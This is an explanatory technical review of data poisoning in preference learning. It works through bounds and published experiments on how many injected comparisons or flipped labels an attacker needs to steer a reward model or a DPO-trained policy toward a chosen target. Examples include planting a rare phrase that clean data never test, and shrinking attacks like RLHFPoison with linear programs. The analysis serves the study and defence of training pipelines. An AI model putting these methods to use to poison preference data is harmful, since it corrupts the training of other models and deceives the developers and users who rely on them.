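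When $w^* \cdot g$ is positive, identical comparisons with feature differences along $g$ achieve the bound. The attacker rounds $w^* \cdot g/0.2785$ up to a whole number $N$, solves $u/(1+e^u) = w^* \cdot g/N$ for $u$, and sets every feature difference $z$ to $u\,g/(w^* \cdot g)$. Substituting these values into the stationarity condition gives exactly $g$. When $w^* \cdot g$ is zero or negative, the bound gives no information, and one comparison is enough if its feature difference is $g$ multiplied by a suitable number between 1 and 2.

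If feature differences between real outputs are at most $R$ long, each comparison contributes a vector shorter than $R$, because residuals are below 1. This gives a separate length bound, $N \geq |g|/R$. This bound matters most when $w^*$ is small or nearly perpendicular to $g$, since the inner product of $w^*$ and $g$ is then small even if $g$ is large.

### Starting with no data

The constant 0.2785 comes from Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*. They asked how few training examples a teacher needs to make a learning algorithm return a chosen model, assuming that the teacher knows the algorithm and can construct any example. For logistic regression without an offset, they proved that the minimum is

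$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\lambda |w^*|^2}{0.2785} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the bound above with no existing comparisons, since the penalty is then the whole loss and $g = \lambda w^*$.

For $\lambda = 1$ and $|w^*| = 3$, the inner product is 9, and $9/0.2785 = 32.3$, so the attacker needs 33 comparisons. These can be identical, each with a feature difference of length 0.353 in the direction of $w^*$. Under the target model, each has a reward difference of 1.06 and a residual of 0.257, and $33 \times 0.257 \times 0.353$ is about 3, which balances the penalty's gradient. If feature differences can have length up to 2, the length bound requires only 2 comparisons, so it is the weaker bound here.

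The number of injected comparisons needed grows with the square of the target's length $|w^*|$. Doubling the length from 3 to 6 raises the number from 33 to 130. The number is also proportional to the penalty $\lambda$, so with $\lambda = 0.01$ a single comparison can produce a target of length 3.

Other learners need quite different numbers of examples. With the same penalty and target, Liu and Zhu's formulas give 9 for a support vector machine and 1 for least-squares regression with a penalty. Least-squares regression needs only one because the teacher can choose any number as the label, whereas a preference label has only two values.

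They also show that one example is enough for logistic regression if the teacher only cares which side of the decision boundary each input falls on. The equivalent for a reward model is an attacker who only cares about the order of outputs. Any positive multiple of $w^*$ gives the same order, so the attacker can aim for a very small multiple. With no existing data to outweigh, the attacker needs more than one comparison only to make the reward differences large.

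Liu and Zhu's teacher is more powerful than most attackers because it can construct any feature vector. They leave aside the case where the teacher has to choose from a fixed pool, which is often closer to the situation of someone planting comparisons of real answers. If no available comparison has a component in the direction of $g$, the attacker can't reach the target with any number of them.

### Reversing a 60–40 record

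In the two-item example, the gradient at a difference $d$ is $100\,\sigma(d) - 60$. At the target of −0.405, the model gives A a 40% chance of winning, so $g = 40 - 60 = -20$. An ordinary win for B has $z = -1$ and a residual of 0.4 at the target, so reaching the target takes $20/0.4 = 50$ such wins. A then has 60 wins and B has 90, and $\log(60/90)$ is −0.405, as required.

The inner product $w^* \cdot g$ is $0.405 \times 20 = 8.11$, and dividing by 0.2785 gives 29.1. So 30 comparisons are enough if each has a feature difference about 2.5 times as long as an ordinary one. The table gives the same calculation for other targets, without a penalty.

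| Target for A's reward minus B's | Ordinary wins for B | Fewest comparisons of any size | Length of each feature difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 6.4 |
| 0 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| −0.1 | 27 | 5 | 8.1 |
| −0.405 | 50 | 30 | 2.5 |
| −1 | 124 | 119 | 1.2 |
| −2 | 404 | 346 | 0.6 |

As in the earlier refits, one extreme comparison can remove A's lead, but no single comparison can give B a large one.

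For the largest lead in the table, a target of −2, the best feature differences are shorter than ordinary ones. An ordinary win for B has a residual of 0.12, while a comparison with a difference of 0.6 has a residual of 0.23 and almost twice the push per unit of length. An attacker who wants a strong preference for B therefore does best by repeating comparisons with small feature differences many times.

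### Adding to an existing dataset

Nika and colleagues extend the argument to an attacker who adds comparisons to data that someone else collected. Their agent moves through a sequence of states, and annotators compare whole sequences of its actions. Rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and a chatbot that gives a single answer corresponds to $\gamma = 0$. The attacker wants a particular policy, knows the environment, the existing data and the learning method, and can choose feature differences freely. The reward is linear, and each step's feature vector has length at most 1.

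Theorem 4.1 covers the case where nothing keeps the learned policy close to a reference model. The best policy then always takes the same action in a given state. For this to be the attacker's policy, the reward must rank that policy above every policy that differs from it in a single state. Requiring a margin of at least $\epsilon'$ over each of these policies gives a set of linear inequalities. Nika and colleagues obtain $w^*$ by projecting the current estimate $\hat{w}$ onto the region that satisfies these inequalities.

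The theorem states that $|w^* \cdot g|/0.2785$ comparisons, rounded up, are enough. It then bounds this number without using $g$:

$$N \leq \left\lceil \frac{2n+\lambda}{0.2785}\left(\frac{(\epsilon')^2 SA}{s^2} + |\hat{w}|\,\frac{\epsilon'\sqrt{SA}}{s}\right)\right\rceil$$

Here $n$ is the number of existing comparisons, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $s$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of inequalities. When $s$ is small, some inequalities are hard to satisfy with a parameter vector of small norm.

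This is an upper bound, so the attack may need far fewer comparisons. The factor $2n + \lambda$ comes from the inequality $|g| \leq (2n+\lambda)\,|w^* - \hat{w}|$, which assumes that each comparison could add a curvature of 2. Applying the same inequality to the two-item reversal, with a negligible penalty, gives 237 comparisons instead of 30. Each comparison in that example adds a curvature of at most 1/4, and replacing $2n$ with $n/4$ lowers the bound to 30.

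Another problem with the theorem's statement is that it places every added comparison along $w^*$. This is correct when there are no existing data, but identical comparisons along $w^*$ can only cancel a gradient that points along $w^*$, and existing data can make the gradient $g$ point elsewhere. The proof of Theorem 4.1 in the appendix correctly places the comparisons along $g$. The supporting lemma again states them along $w^*$, but its proof uses $g$ when checking stationarity.

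In the two-feature example from the previous section, the attacker wants to raise the weight on cited sources from 0 to 0.20 and leave the weight on length at −1.10. The gradient at this target is 0 for length and 1 for sources. One comparison along $g$, in which the preferred answer has 2.7 more sources than the other, produces exactly these weights. In a comparison along $w^*$ with the magnitude given in the theorem, the answers would differ mostly in length, and the weight on sources would rise by less than 0.01.

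Even with the right direction, the formula $|w^* \cdot g|/0.2785$ doesn't always give the minimum number of comparisons. When the inner product is negative, the absolute value makes the result too high. For example, the formula gives four comparisons for lowering A's lead from 0.405 to 0.2, although one is enough. When the inner product is zero, the formula can give zero for a target that needs one comparison, such as a tie between A and B.

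The theorem also requires $\gamma \geq 1 - 2|w^*|/1.2785$, which keeps a comparison along $w^*$ within the longest possible feature difference, $2/(1-\gamma)$. For a chatbot, $|w^*|$ must be at least 0.64, so the theorem doesn't cover the two-item reversal. With feature differences of at most 2, that reversal takes 33 comparisons instead of 30. The requirement is stricter for comparisons along $g$, because their length increases as the angle between $g$ and $w^*$ approaches 90 degrees.

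### Policies with a reference model

With the usual RLHF penalty of strength $\beta$, the trained policy depends on the size of the rewards as well as the order in which they rank responses. By the formula behind DPO, a target policy $\pi^*$ requires a reward of $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus any term that depends only on the prompt. A smaller $\beta$ shrinks the reward differences the attacker must create, so the attack needs fewer injected comparisons.

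For instance, suppose the reference model produces A and B equally often, and the attacker wants the trained policy to produce B 98% of the time. The reward difference has to be $-3.89\beta$. Starting from the 60–40 record, this takes at least 811 injected comparisons when $\beta = 1$ but only 28 when $\beta = 0.1$. With the smaller $\beta$, a modestly higher reward for B is enough for policy training to make the policy produce B almost every time.

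Theorem 4.2 gives an upper bound for this setting when the attacker accepts a policy within a certain distance of the target:

$$N \leq O\!\left(\frac{\beta^2(K-\epsilon')^2}{(1-\gamma)^2\mu^2|\Gamma|^2} + \frac{n}{(1-\gamma)^4\mu^4}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy to the target policy, $\epsilon'$ is now the permitted divergence between the target and learned policies, and $\Gamma$ measures how the average features of those two policies differ. $\mu$ is again an eigenvalue of the average of $zz^\top$ over the existing comparisons, but this time it is the smallest one. The $O$ notation hides a constant, so the formula doesn't give an actual count.

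The bound becomes looser as coverage gets worse, because a small $\mu$ weakens the proof's control over how long the reward parameter vector might be. Reducing $\mu$ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the second term by 10,000, but this does not mean that poor coverage makes the attack harder. In the two-feature example, the poorly covered feature took fewer injected comparisons to change.

There is also a discrepancy in the second term, which is proportional to $n$ in the theorem's statement but to $n^2$ in the last line of its proof. This doesn't matter much if the attacker aims for an exact target. Nika and colleagues give a separate bound for that case, and it grows only linearly:

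$$N \leq \left\lceil\frac{1}{0.2785}\left(\lambda|w^*|^2 + \frac{2n|w^*|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\right\rceil$$

For a chatbot, each existing comparison contributes a gradient of length at most 2, so the whole dataset contributes at most $2n$. The bound on injections assumes the worst case, in which every existing comparison contributes the largest possible gradient against the target. With 10,000 comparisons, $\lambda = 1$ and $|w^*| = 3$, the bound is about 215,500 injections, over 20 times the size of the clean dataset, so we can learn very little from it about how robust the model is.

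### DPO and the comparison with RLHF

The same argument works for DPO with log-linear policies. Let $\theta^*$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ be the parameters of the target and reference policies. The penalty in Nika and colleagues' version of DPO pulls the fitted parameters towards $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, so the relevant length is the distance $D = |\theta^* - \theta_{\text{ref}}|$. If the attacker starts with no data, the attacker needs $\lambda D^2/0.2785$ comparisons, rounded up.

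The table gives the main bounds for a chatbot, leaving out rounding and the attacker's tolerance. For DPO, $\hat{\theta}$ is the estimate from the clean data.

| Method and existing data | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, none | $\lambda\lvert w^*\rvert^2/0.2785$ | the same, for a fixed $w^*$ |
| RLHF, $n$ comparisons | $(\lambda\lvert w^*\rvert^2 + 2n\lvert w^*\rvert)/0.2785$ | none stated |
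| DPO, none | $\lambda D^2/0.2785$ | $\lambda D^2/0.2785$ |
| DPO, $n$ comparisons | $(n\beta+\lambda)\,\lvert\hat{\theta}-\theta^*\rvert\,(3\lvert\theta^*\rvert+\lvert\theta_{\text{ref}}\rvert)/0.2785$ | $\lambda D^2/0.2785 - n$ |

The lower bound in the first row comes from Liu and Zhu, and the rest of the table comes from Nika and colleagues. When a tolerance is allowed, the DPO bounds for the case with no existing data keep the same form. But the upper and lower bounds hold for different ranges of the tolerance, so they don't determine exactly how many injected comparisons are needed.

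The lower bound in the last row counts every clean comparison as if it helped the attacker. The total number of clean and injected comparisons must be at least the number the attacker would need with no clean data, so subtracting the $n$ clean comparisons gives a valid bound. But the bound weakens as the clean dataset grows, and with $\lambda = 1$ and $D = 3$ it falls below zero at 33 clean comparisons.

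Nika and colleagues use a construction that Liu and Zhu designed for models with an offset. It uses two equal groups of examples, so the total number of examples is always even. DPO doesn't need this construction, because writing the loss in terms of $\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}$ removes the reference parameters. In this example, 33 identical comparisons are then enough, instead of 34.

The number of injected comparisons needed for DPO with no data doesn't depend on $\beta$, but the required feature differences do. The loss multiplies each difference by $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ requires longer differences. If no difference can be longer than 2, the number of comparisons rises from 33 to 43 at $\beta = 0.1$ and to 310 at $\beta = 0.01$.

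In Theorem 6.1, Nika and colleagues divide the lower bound for DPO by the upper bound for RLHF. They conclude that the number of injected comparisons needed to attack DPO is at least this ratio times the number needed to attack RLHF. The ratio grows with the distance between the target and reference policies, which they interpret as DPO having a stronger tendency than RLHF to stay near the reference model under attack.

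The inequality is valid, but it favours DPO only when the ratio exceeds 1. With $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$, the same features for both methods, and 10,000 clean comparisons, the ratio is negative until $D$ reaches 53 and doesn't exceed 1 until $D$ is about 2,020. Since a feature difference can have length 2, a policy that far from the reference could differ from it by thousands in log-odds. The bound's assumption is therefore very restrictive in this example. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound needs either a distant target or a small dataset, but they call the assumption unrestrictive because targets often differ greatly from the reference.

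With no clean data, the theorem favours DPO, but this seems to be because of how the penalties are defined. If both methods use the same features, DPO's implied reward parameters are $w = \beta(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})$. In terms of $w$, the DPO loss is the reward model's loss with $\lambda/\beta^2$ in place of $\lambda$. At $\beta = 0.1$, its penalty on the reward is therefore 100 times as strong. If $\lambda$ were chosen separately for each method to make these penalties equal, both would need the same number of injected comparisons. The result is better evidence that a strong penalty towards the reference model helps than that DPO itself is safer.

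### A fixed number or a fixed share?

Whether more clean data protects a reward model depends on how $g$ changes as the data grow. If new clean comparisons come from the same source, then on average each one adds about the same gradient at $w^*$. When that average isn't zero, $g$ grows in proportion to $n$, so the attacker has to control a fixed share of the final dataset.

Reversing a 6,000–4,000 record takes 5,000 ordinary wins for B, or 2,913 comparisons with the best feature differences. These make up about 33% and 23% of the enlarged dataset, the same shares as in the smaller example. With a hundred times as much clean data, an attacker therefore needs a hundred times as many injected comparisons, but the same poisoning rate.

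The situation changes when the attacker wants to alter a feature that never differs within a clean comparison. Only the penalty then holds its weight at zero. Suppose the attacker wants to raise this weight to $s$ and leave everything else alone. The clean gradients still balance the penalty on the other weights at the target, so all that remains of $g$ is $\lambda s$ in the direction of the new feature. The count is

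$$N = \left\lceil\frac{\lambda s^2}{0.2785}\right\rceil$$

which doesn't include $n$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $s = 3$, it is again 33, whether there are a hundred clean comparisons or a million. The feature could be an unusual phrase that appears only in planted text.

Suppose the attacker wants to raise a feature's weight from 0 to 1, with $\lambda = 1$. In some share of the clean comparisons, the two options differ only by one unit of this feature, and annotators split evenly on these comparisons. The table shows the minimum number of injections needed.

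| Clean comparisons | Feature never differs | Differs in 1 in 1,000 | Differs in all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 12 | about 8,300 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 87 | about 83,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 834 | about 830,000 |

The middle column eventually grows in proportion to the dataset, but the required share stays below about 0.1% for the two larger datasets. Only the comparisons that test a feature protect its weight, and a very large dataset can contain very few of them. Collecting another million comparisons of the same kind helps only to the extent that they involve that feature.

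When the target $w^*$ is close to the current estimate $\hat{w}$, $g$ is approximately $H(w^* - \hat{w})$, where $H$ is the Hessian, so a shift in a direction with little curvature leaves only a small gradient to cancel. An attacker who wants a particular outcome can therefore choose whichever target produces it with the fewest injected comparisons.

In the two-feature example, the attacker's preferred answer is one unit longer than its rival and cites one more source, but its reward starts 1.10 lower. Closing that gap by changing only the length weight takes 200 ordinary comparisons, because 400 existing ones support that weight. Raising the sources weight to 1.10 has the same effect on this pair and takes only 20. A count calculated for one target parameter can therefore greatly overstate how many comparisons the attacker needs to get the outcome they want.

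The fixed count assumes that $\lambda$ stays the same as the data grow. Some developers instead average the loss over the comparisons and add a penalty of fixed strength, which is equivalent to making $\lambda$ in the summed loss proportional to the total number of comparisons, including the injected ones. Changing the weight of even a completely uncovered feature then requires injecting a fixed share of the comparisons. With a penalty of 0.001 on the average loss, raising an unused weight to 3 takes 334 injections for 10,000 clean comparisons and about 33,400 for a million. The same penalty would also shrink the weight of any rare feature that honest annotators care about.

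All these counts assume fixed features and a fit that fully minimises the loss. Nika and colleagues leave open whether such attacks are feasible for more general models. When developers train the whole network, the planted comparisons can also change the features. A phrase that barely changes the original features might gain a feature of its own during training, and the attack could then need fewer comparisons than calculated. On the other hand, real planted text usually also differs in many well-covered features from the response it is paired with, and the attacker has to keep those differences from moving the other weights away from their targets.

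## How many flipped labels are needed instead?

Flipping existing labels usually takes fewer changes than injecting ordinary comparisons. In the 60–40 example, 10 flips produce a tie and 20 reverse the difference, whereas an attacker who injects ordinary wins for B needs 20 for a tie and 50 for the same reversal. But flips can only use the feature differences already in the dataset, so a few injected comparisons can sometimes reach a target that no number of flips can.

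### Why a flip counts for more than an injection

Flipping a label changes the gradient of the loss by exactly the comparison's feature difference $z$, whatever the parameters, because the residuals before and after the flip sum to 1. An injected comparison contributes only its feature difference times its residual, which is small when the target model already assigns high probability to the injected label.

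As before, let $g$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the target parameter $w^*$. Flipping a set $F$ of comparisons makes $w^*$ the new estimate exactly when

$$\sum_{i \in F} z_i = -g$$

To reverse the 60–40 record, the attacker has to cancel a gradient of −20. Every win for A has $z = +1$, so this takes 20 flips, and the record becomes 40–60. The table shows the number of changes needed to lower the difference to each target or below.

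| Target for A's reward minus B's | Flips | Injected ordinary wins for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| −0.405 | 20 | 50 |
| −1 | 34 | 124 |
| −2 | 49 | 404 |

A flip replaces about $1/(1-p)$ injections, where $1-p$ is the residual of a win for B at the target. At a target of −2 this residual is 0.12, so each flip replaces about eight injections. An attacker who can choose feature differences freely may do better by injecting, since one comparison with a large feature difference is enough for a tie.

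If no existing feature difference is longer than $R$, the attacker needs at least $|g|/R$ flips. Yang and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for log-linear DPO, which is $|g|/(2\beta)$ when feature vectors have length at most 1. They point out that a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip, so cancelling the same $g$ may take more of them. However, the data's part of $g$ also contains a factor of $\beta$, so for a fixed target policy, a smaller $\beta$ mainly makes the penalty's part harder to cancel.

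Flips can't change the weight of a feature that never differs between the two outputs in a comparison, because every $z$ has a zero in that position. In the previous section, 33 injections gave such a feature a weight of 3, however large the clean dataset was. A developer who chooses all the outputs and lets outsiders supply only the verdicts therefore prevents that attack, at least with fixed features. Features that differ in only a few comparisons are still vulnerable to flips. In the example with answer length and cited sources, raising the weight on sources to 1.10 takes 5 flips, compared with 20 ordinary injections.

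### Flips that cancel each other

Kusaka and colleagues start from an attack that someone has already designed and look for the smallest set of flips with the same effect. Suppose there are $n$ comparisons with one label each, and let $f_i$ be 1 if the attacker flips comparison $i$ and 0 otherwise. Without a penalty, the estimate satisfies

$$\sum_i z_i\left(1 - f_i - \sigma(w \cdot z_i)\right) = 0$$

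This equation depends on the flips only through the sum $\sum_i f_i z_i$, so two sets of flips with the same sum give the same estimate, even if the developer adds a penalty.

For example, if an attacker flips ten labels in the 60–40 record, six wins for A and four for B, the record becomes 58–42, which flipping just two of A's wins would also achieve. A single flip can also replace flips that don't cancel each other. Flipping one comparison with $z = (1,1)$ has the same effect as flipping two comparisons, one with $z = (1,0)$ and one with $z = (0,1)$.

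If $a_i$ marks the flips in the original attack, the cheapest replacement solves

$$\min_f \sum_i f_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i f_i z_i = \sum_i a_i z_i, \qquad 0 \leq f_i \leq 1$$

Kusaka and colleagues allow fractional values of $f_i$, which turns a hard search over subsets into a linear program that standard software can solve. A value of 0.3 means 30% of the annotators of that pair change their verdict. With one annotator per pair, the attacker has to round each value to 0 or 1, which slightly changes the estimate.

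The program has one equation for each of the $d$ features and one unknown for each of the $n$ comparisons. If the feature differences are linearly independent, which requires $n \leq d$, the original attack is the only solution, so the attacker cannot improve on it. Extra comparisons give the attacker more ways to produce the same sum.

They also reduce the damage from rounding. A linear program of this form has an optimal solution with at most $d$ fractional values, so with $d = 1{,}000$ features and 100,000 comparisons, the attacker needs to round at most 1% of the labels.

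### Bounds on the number of flips

The bounds use a matrix $P$ that projects a set of label changes onto the part that affects the estimate. If every change cancels out, $Pa$ is zero. The smallest possible number of flips is at least

$$\frac{\sum_i (Pa)_i^2}{\max_i |(Pa)_i|}$$

In the attack with ten flips, every entry of $Pa$ is 0.02 or −0.02, so the bound is $100 \times 0.0004/0.02 = 2$, which is exactly the number of flips required.

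Kusaka and colleagues' upper bound is less useful. It mixes the original attack with its projection, and the weight on the projection depends on how far the attacked label probabilities stay from 0 and 1. When each pair has one label, every probability is 0 or 1, so the weight is zero and the bound is generally the original number of flips. In their experiments, the sum $\sum_i |(Pa)_i|$ was a good upper estimate whenever it was below the original number, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

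The method was tested on random feature vectors with 1,000 or 3,000 features. One attack flipped each label with probability 10%, and the other was a version of RLHFPoison, which flips labels to favour outputs with a chosen property. The attacks needed fewer flipped labels once there were roughly five times as many comparisons as features, and the reduction grew with the dataset, though more slowly for RLHFPoison. The lower bound and the upper estimate differed by a factor of about 3 to 4.

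A rough calculation explains the threshold for random flips. With $d$ random features and $n$ comparisons, the projection keeps about $d/n$ of the squared length of the original change. At a 10% flip rate, the upper estimate falls below the original number of flips once $n$ exceeds about $6d$. With 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, the estimate is about 2,500 flips, compared with the original 10,000.

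With one annotator per pair and a large enough dataset, rounding changed the predicted preferences by about a tenth as much as the original attack had. With more annotators per pair, the rounding error was smaller because the attacker could match the fractional values more closely.

Kusaka and colleagues also prove that adding features can't reduce the number of flips needed to reach a given target reward, because each new feature adds an equation that the flips have to satisfy. They conclude that reward models with more features are more robust to label flips, but the theorem supports this only for an attacker who wants one particular reward function. An attacker who just wants longer answers can choose among many targets, and extra features may add targets that need fewer flips. Having many features also makes separation more likely, and a few flips can then change the estimate a lot.

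### Fewer flips in trained language models

Kusaka and colleagues then trained three language models with DPO on two public datasets. RLHFPoison flipped 5% of the labels to make the models write longer answers, and the researchers used the linear program to search for a replacement with fewer flips. The program treated the features from before training as fixed, although DPO updated the whole model. The table shows how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on clean labels.

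| Dataset and model | Reduction in flips | Length increase, original attack | Length increase, reduced attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

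HH-RLHF has 160,800 comparisons and PKU-SafeRLHF has 73,907, while the models have between 3,072 and 5,120 features. The savings are larger for the larger dataset and for models with fewer features, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, with only 3,820 comparisons, there are no savings because the features outnumber the training comparisons.

The theory also predicts that the reduced attack will have the same effect as the original. This roughly held for two of the models on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the third wrote noticeably longer answers after the reduced attack. On HH-RLHF, the effect on Phi-3.5-mini halved while the number of flips fell by only 30%. The two Llama results on HH-RLHF are too noisy to interpret closely, since the standard errors for the original attack were 36 and 55 percentage points.

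The experiments don't include a control in which RLHFPoison flips fewer labels, so it is hard to tell whether the linear program preserved the effect on HH-RLHF or whether a smaller ordinary attack would have worked as well. The stronger evidence for the method comes from the synthetic data, where the features really were fixed.

Even there, the method assumes an attacker who knows all the features and labels, which an individual annotator rarely would. The theory also assumes that training fully minimises the loss. For a developer, the results mainly show that fewer flips may be enough than a known attack uses.

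### Choosing flips for a target parameter

Yang and colleagues start from a target parameter instead of an existing attack, and they don't allow fractional flips. For log-linear DPO, each flip adds a fixed vector $v_i = \beta z_i$ to the gradient, so the attacker has to find the fewest vectors that sum to $-g$. This is a form of sparse approximation, which means building a given vector from a few members of a fixed collection.

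An exact solution often doesn't exist. In the two-item example, flips can produce only 101 different records, so they can't produce most reward differences. Yang and colleagues therefore accept a remaining gradient of length up to $\varepsilon$. If the curvature of the loss is at least $m$ in every direction, the estimate lies within $\varepsilon/m$ of the target. The penalty alone guarantees $m \geq \lambda$.

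They propose two search methods. One is greedy: at each step it flips the comparison whose vector is most closely aligned with the gradient that remains, and then subtracts that vector. The other minimises

$$|\text{remaining gradient}|^2 + M^2 \times (\text{number of flips})$$

using algorithms for finding short vectors in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points. A large $M$ can make the method prefer too few flips, or none at all. A small $M$ provides little protection against meaningless solutions, such as flipping one comparison three times. Yang and colleagues prove that no single $M$ works for every dataset.

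The guarantee for the greedy method depends on the coherence $c$, the largest absolute cosine between any two of the vectors. Suppose some set of $K$ flips reaches the target exactly. If the shortest vector has length $b$ and the longest has length $B$, the greedy method finds this set whenever

$$c < \frac{b}{(2K-1)B}$$

This condition is hard to meet for large datasets. When there are more vectors than dimensions, some of them have to point in similar directions, and the Welch bound gives the lowest possible coherence. With 100,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, $c$ is at least 0.015, so the guarantee covers at most 33 flips even if the vectors are spread as evenly as possible. Real datasets contain similar comparisons, so the guarantee covers even fewer flips.

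An attack can still succeed without finding the original set. If a dataset contains two identical comparisons, no method can tell which one belonged to the set, but flipping either has the same effect. Near-duplicates make it harder to recover a particular set of flips while giving the attacker more ways to cause the same damage.

### When no set of K flips can succeed

More useful for a developer are two conditions that rule out every attack with at most $K$ flips, whatever method the attacker uses. Write $V$ for the matrix whose columns are the vectors $v_i$, and $\|V\|$ for its spectral norm, the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. No such attack succeeds if either

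$$|g| - \varepsilon > \sqrt{K}\,\|V\|$$

or

$$(|g| - \varepsilon)^2 > B^2\left(K + cK(K-1)\right)$$

The first condition holds because a vector of zeros and ones with $K$ ones has Euclidean length $\sqrt{K}$, so $V$ maps it to a vector of length at most $\sqrt{K}\,\|V\|$. The second follows from expanding the squared length of a sum of $K$ vectors. Each vector contributes at most $B^2$, and each of the $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs contributes at most $cB^2$.

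In the two-item example with a linear reward, every vector is $+1$ or $-1$, so $\|V\| = 10$, $B = 1$ and $c = 1$. To reverse the record exactly, the attacker must cancel a gradient of length 20. The spectral condition rules out attacks with up to 3 flips, while the coherence condition rules out attacks with up to 19. The coherence result is the best possible, because 20 flips succeed.

The spectral condition can be much stronger when the data cover many features. Suppose 10,000 comparisons are divided equally among 100 features, and each comparison differs by one unit of a single feature. Many of the comparisons are identical, so $c$ is again 1. If $|g| = 500$, the coherence condition implies only that the attacker needs at least 500 flips. But $\|V\|$ is still 10, so the spectral condition raises this minimum to 2,500.

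If more clean data are added from the same source, $|g|$ and $\|V\|^2$ both grow roughly in proportion to the dataset, so the number of flips that the spectral condition rules out does too. This again corresponds to a fixed poisoning rate.

Both conditions apply to one target at a time, since $g$ depends on $w^*$. To certify that an outcome is safe, a developer would have to check every target that leads to it, and Yang and colleagues don't provide a way to do this.

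### Tests of the search methods

In each experiment, Yang and colleagues picked a random set of flips and used the sum of its vectors to define the target, which guaranteed that a solution existed. The experiments therefore show whether the methods can recover a hidden attack, but not how many flips it takes to teach a model something an attacker would want.

On synthetic data, the lattice method searched for 5 flips among 20 random vectors with 64 dimensions. Over 200 trials, it found almost all of them when $M$ was below about 0.68, but its success fell quickly above that. This threshold matches the largest $M$ for which the theory guarantees the fewest flips. A separate guarantee, which rules out flipping one comparison several times, needs $M$ to be at least 1.69. No value satisfied both, but the second guarantee was unnecessary in practice.

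The greedy method searched among 200 vectors with 200 dimensions and a coherence of 0.197. It perfectly recovered hidden sets of up to 3 flips, the range the theory covers. Its success declined only gradually as the hidden set grew towards 60 flips.

The experiments on real preferences used SHP, with each answer represented by 768 fixed features from DistilBERT, a small language model. In a matched test with 50 comparisons and 7 hidden flips, both methods recovered all the flips. The lattice method took 0.69 seconds and the greedy method 0.00014 seconds. With 401 comparisons and 10 hidden flips, the greedy method did better on a subset chosen for low coherence (coherence 0.263) than on a random subset (coherence 0.807). On the random subset, its later mistakes sometimes increased the remaining gradient.

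None of these tests had more comparisons than features. If the vectors are linearly independent, as random ones almost always are, only one combination gives the target, and ordinary linear algebra can find it. The problem becomes hard when comparisons outnumber features, which is also when Kusaka and colleagues found savings. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about attacks on a large dataset with a fixed last layer.

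Yang and colleagues also retrained DPO policies after the attacks. In the test with 7 flips, the total difference between the clean and attacked policies settled at about 0.224. In the other SHP runs, the attacked policies were only about 0.012 from those the hidden flips produced. This small distance is weak evidence of success, because it barely changed even when the lattice method missed most of the hidden flips. Yang and colleagues suggest that different sets of flips can lead to similar policies when the training set is small.

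### When training changes the features

For a neural policy trained with DPO, a flip changes the gradient by $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the two outputs' log-probabilities. The residuals still cancel, but the gradient difference depends on the current parameters. Yang and colleagues can therefore compute the effect of each flip at the target, but that effect will differ at other points in training. The same applies to a neural reward model.

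Cancelling the gradient at the target is also no longer enough. Suppose the reward difference between A and B is the product $ab$ of two parameters, and the record is still 60–40. The gradient is

$$(100\,\sigma(ab) - 60)\,(b,\ a)$$

which is zero at $a = b = 0$. By the gradient condition alone, the attacker could get a tie without flipping anything. But this point is a saddle, and training from almost any other starting point moves away from it towards $ab = 0.405$. For a convex loss, a nearly zero gradient guarantees that the estimate is nearby, but here it doesn't.

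Trained features could also greatly reduce the number of flipped labels an attack needs. Kusaka and colleagues consider a worst case in which the network learns a single feature equal to the attacker's target reward. The flips then have to satisfy only one equation instead of thousands, so the attacker can concentrate on the comparisons where the target reward differs most between the two outputs. The resulting count is a lower bound on the number of flips needed to reach that reward.

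They consider this bound too conservative to describe a realistic attack. It only requires the target to be one possible result of training, and the network may end up with another. A network flexible enough to learn that one feature could usually learn others that fit the altered labels better, and training would then be unlikely to stop at the target.

With RLHF, the gradient identity applies only to the reward model. The effect of a reward error on the policy depends on the penalty, the training algorithm and which policies the model can represent, so Yang and colleagues' guarantees for DPO policies don't apply directly to RLHF policies.

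## What happened when reward models were trained on poisoned preferences?

In most published experiments, altering between 0.3% and 5% of the comparisons changed the trained model in the way the attacker wanted. The share needed depended heavily on the goal, with far fewer changes needed to raise the score of one particular answer than to make answers longer in general. One attack on a reward model had almost no effect even at 5%. The exact results for fixed features don't directly apply to nearly all of these experiments, because they trained the features as well as the last layer.

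### Promoting one output

Wu and colleagues reported success at the lowest poisoning rate. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B as a reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has 30,000 pairs of answers labeled by which one is less harmful. They tried to promote the output that a clean reward model scored lowest, and chose which labels to flip by similarity to that output. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, gave a success rate of 100%, meaning that the target matched or beat every other output in the test. The same rate also pushed the highest-scoring output to the bottom. Accuracy on held-out comparisons hardly changed.

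Wu and colleagues ran this experiment only once, and the others five times, because it required so much computation. They attribute the low rate to the near-identical outputs mentioned earlier, which occur because the dataset reuses a limited set of prompts and responses. This explanation seems plausible, but testing it directly would require removing the near-duplicates and repeating the attack. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on interpreting reward models, cites the 0.3% figure for both gradient-based and similarity-based attacks, but Wu and colleagues obtained it only with similarity-based attacks on this one dataset.

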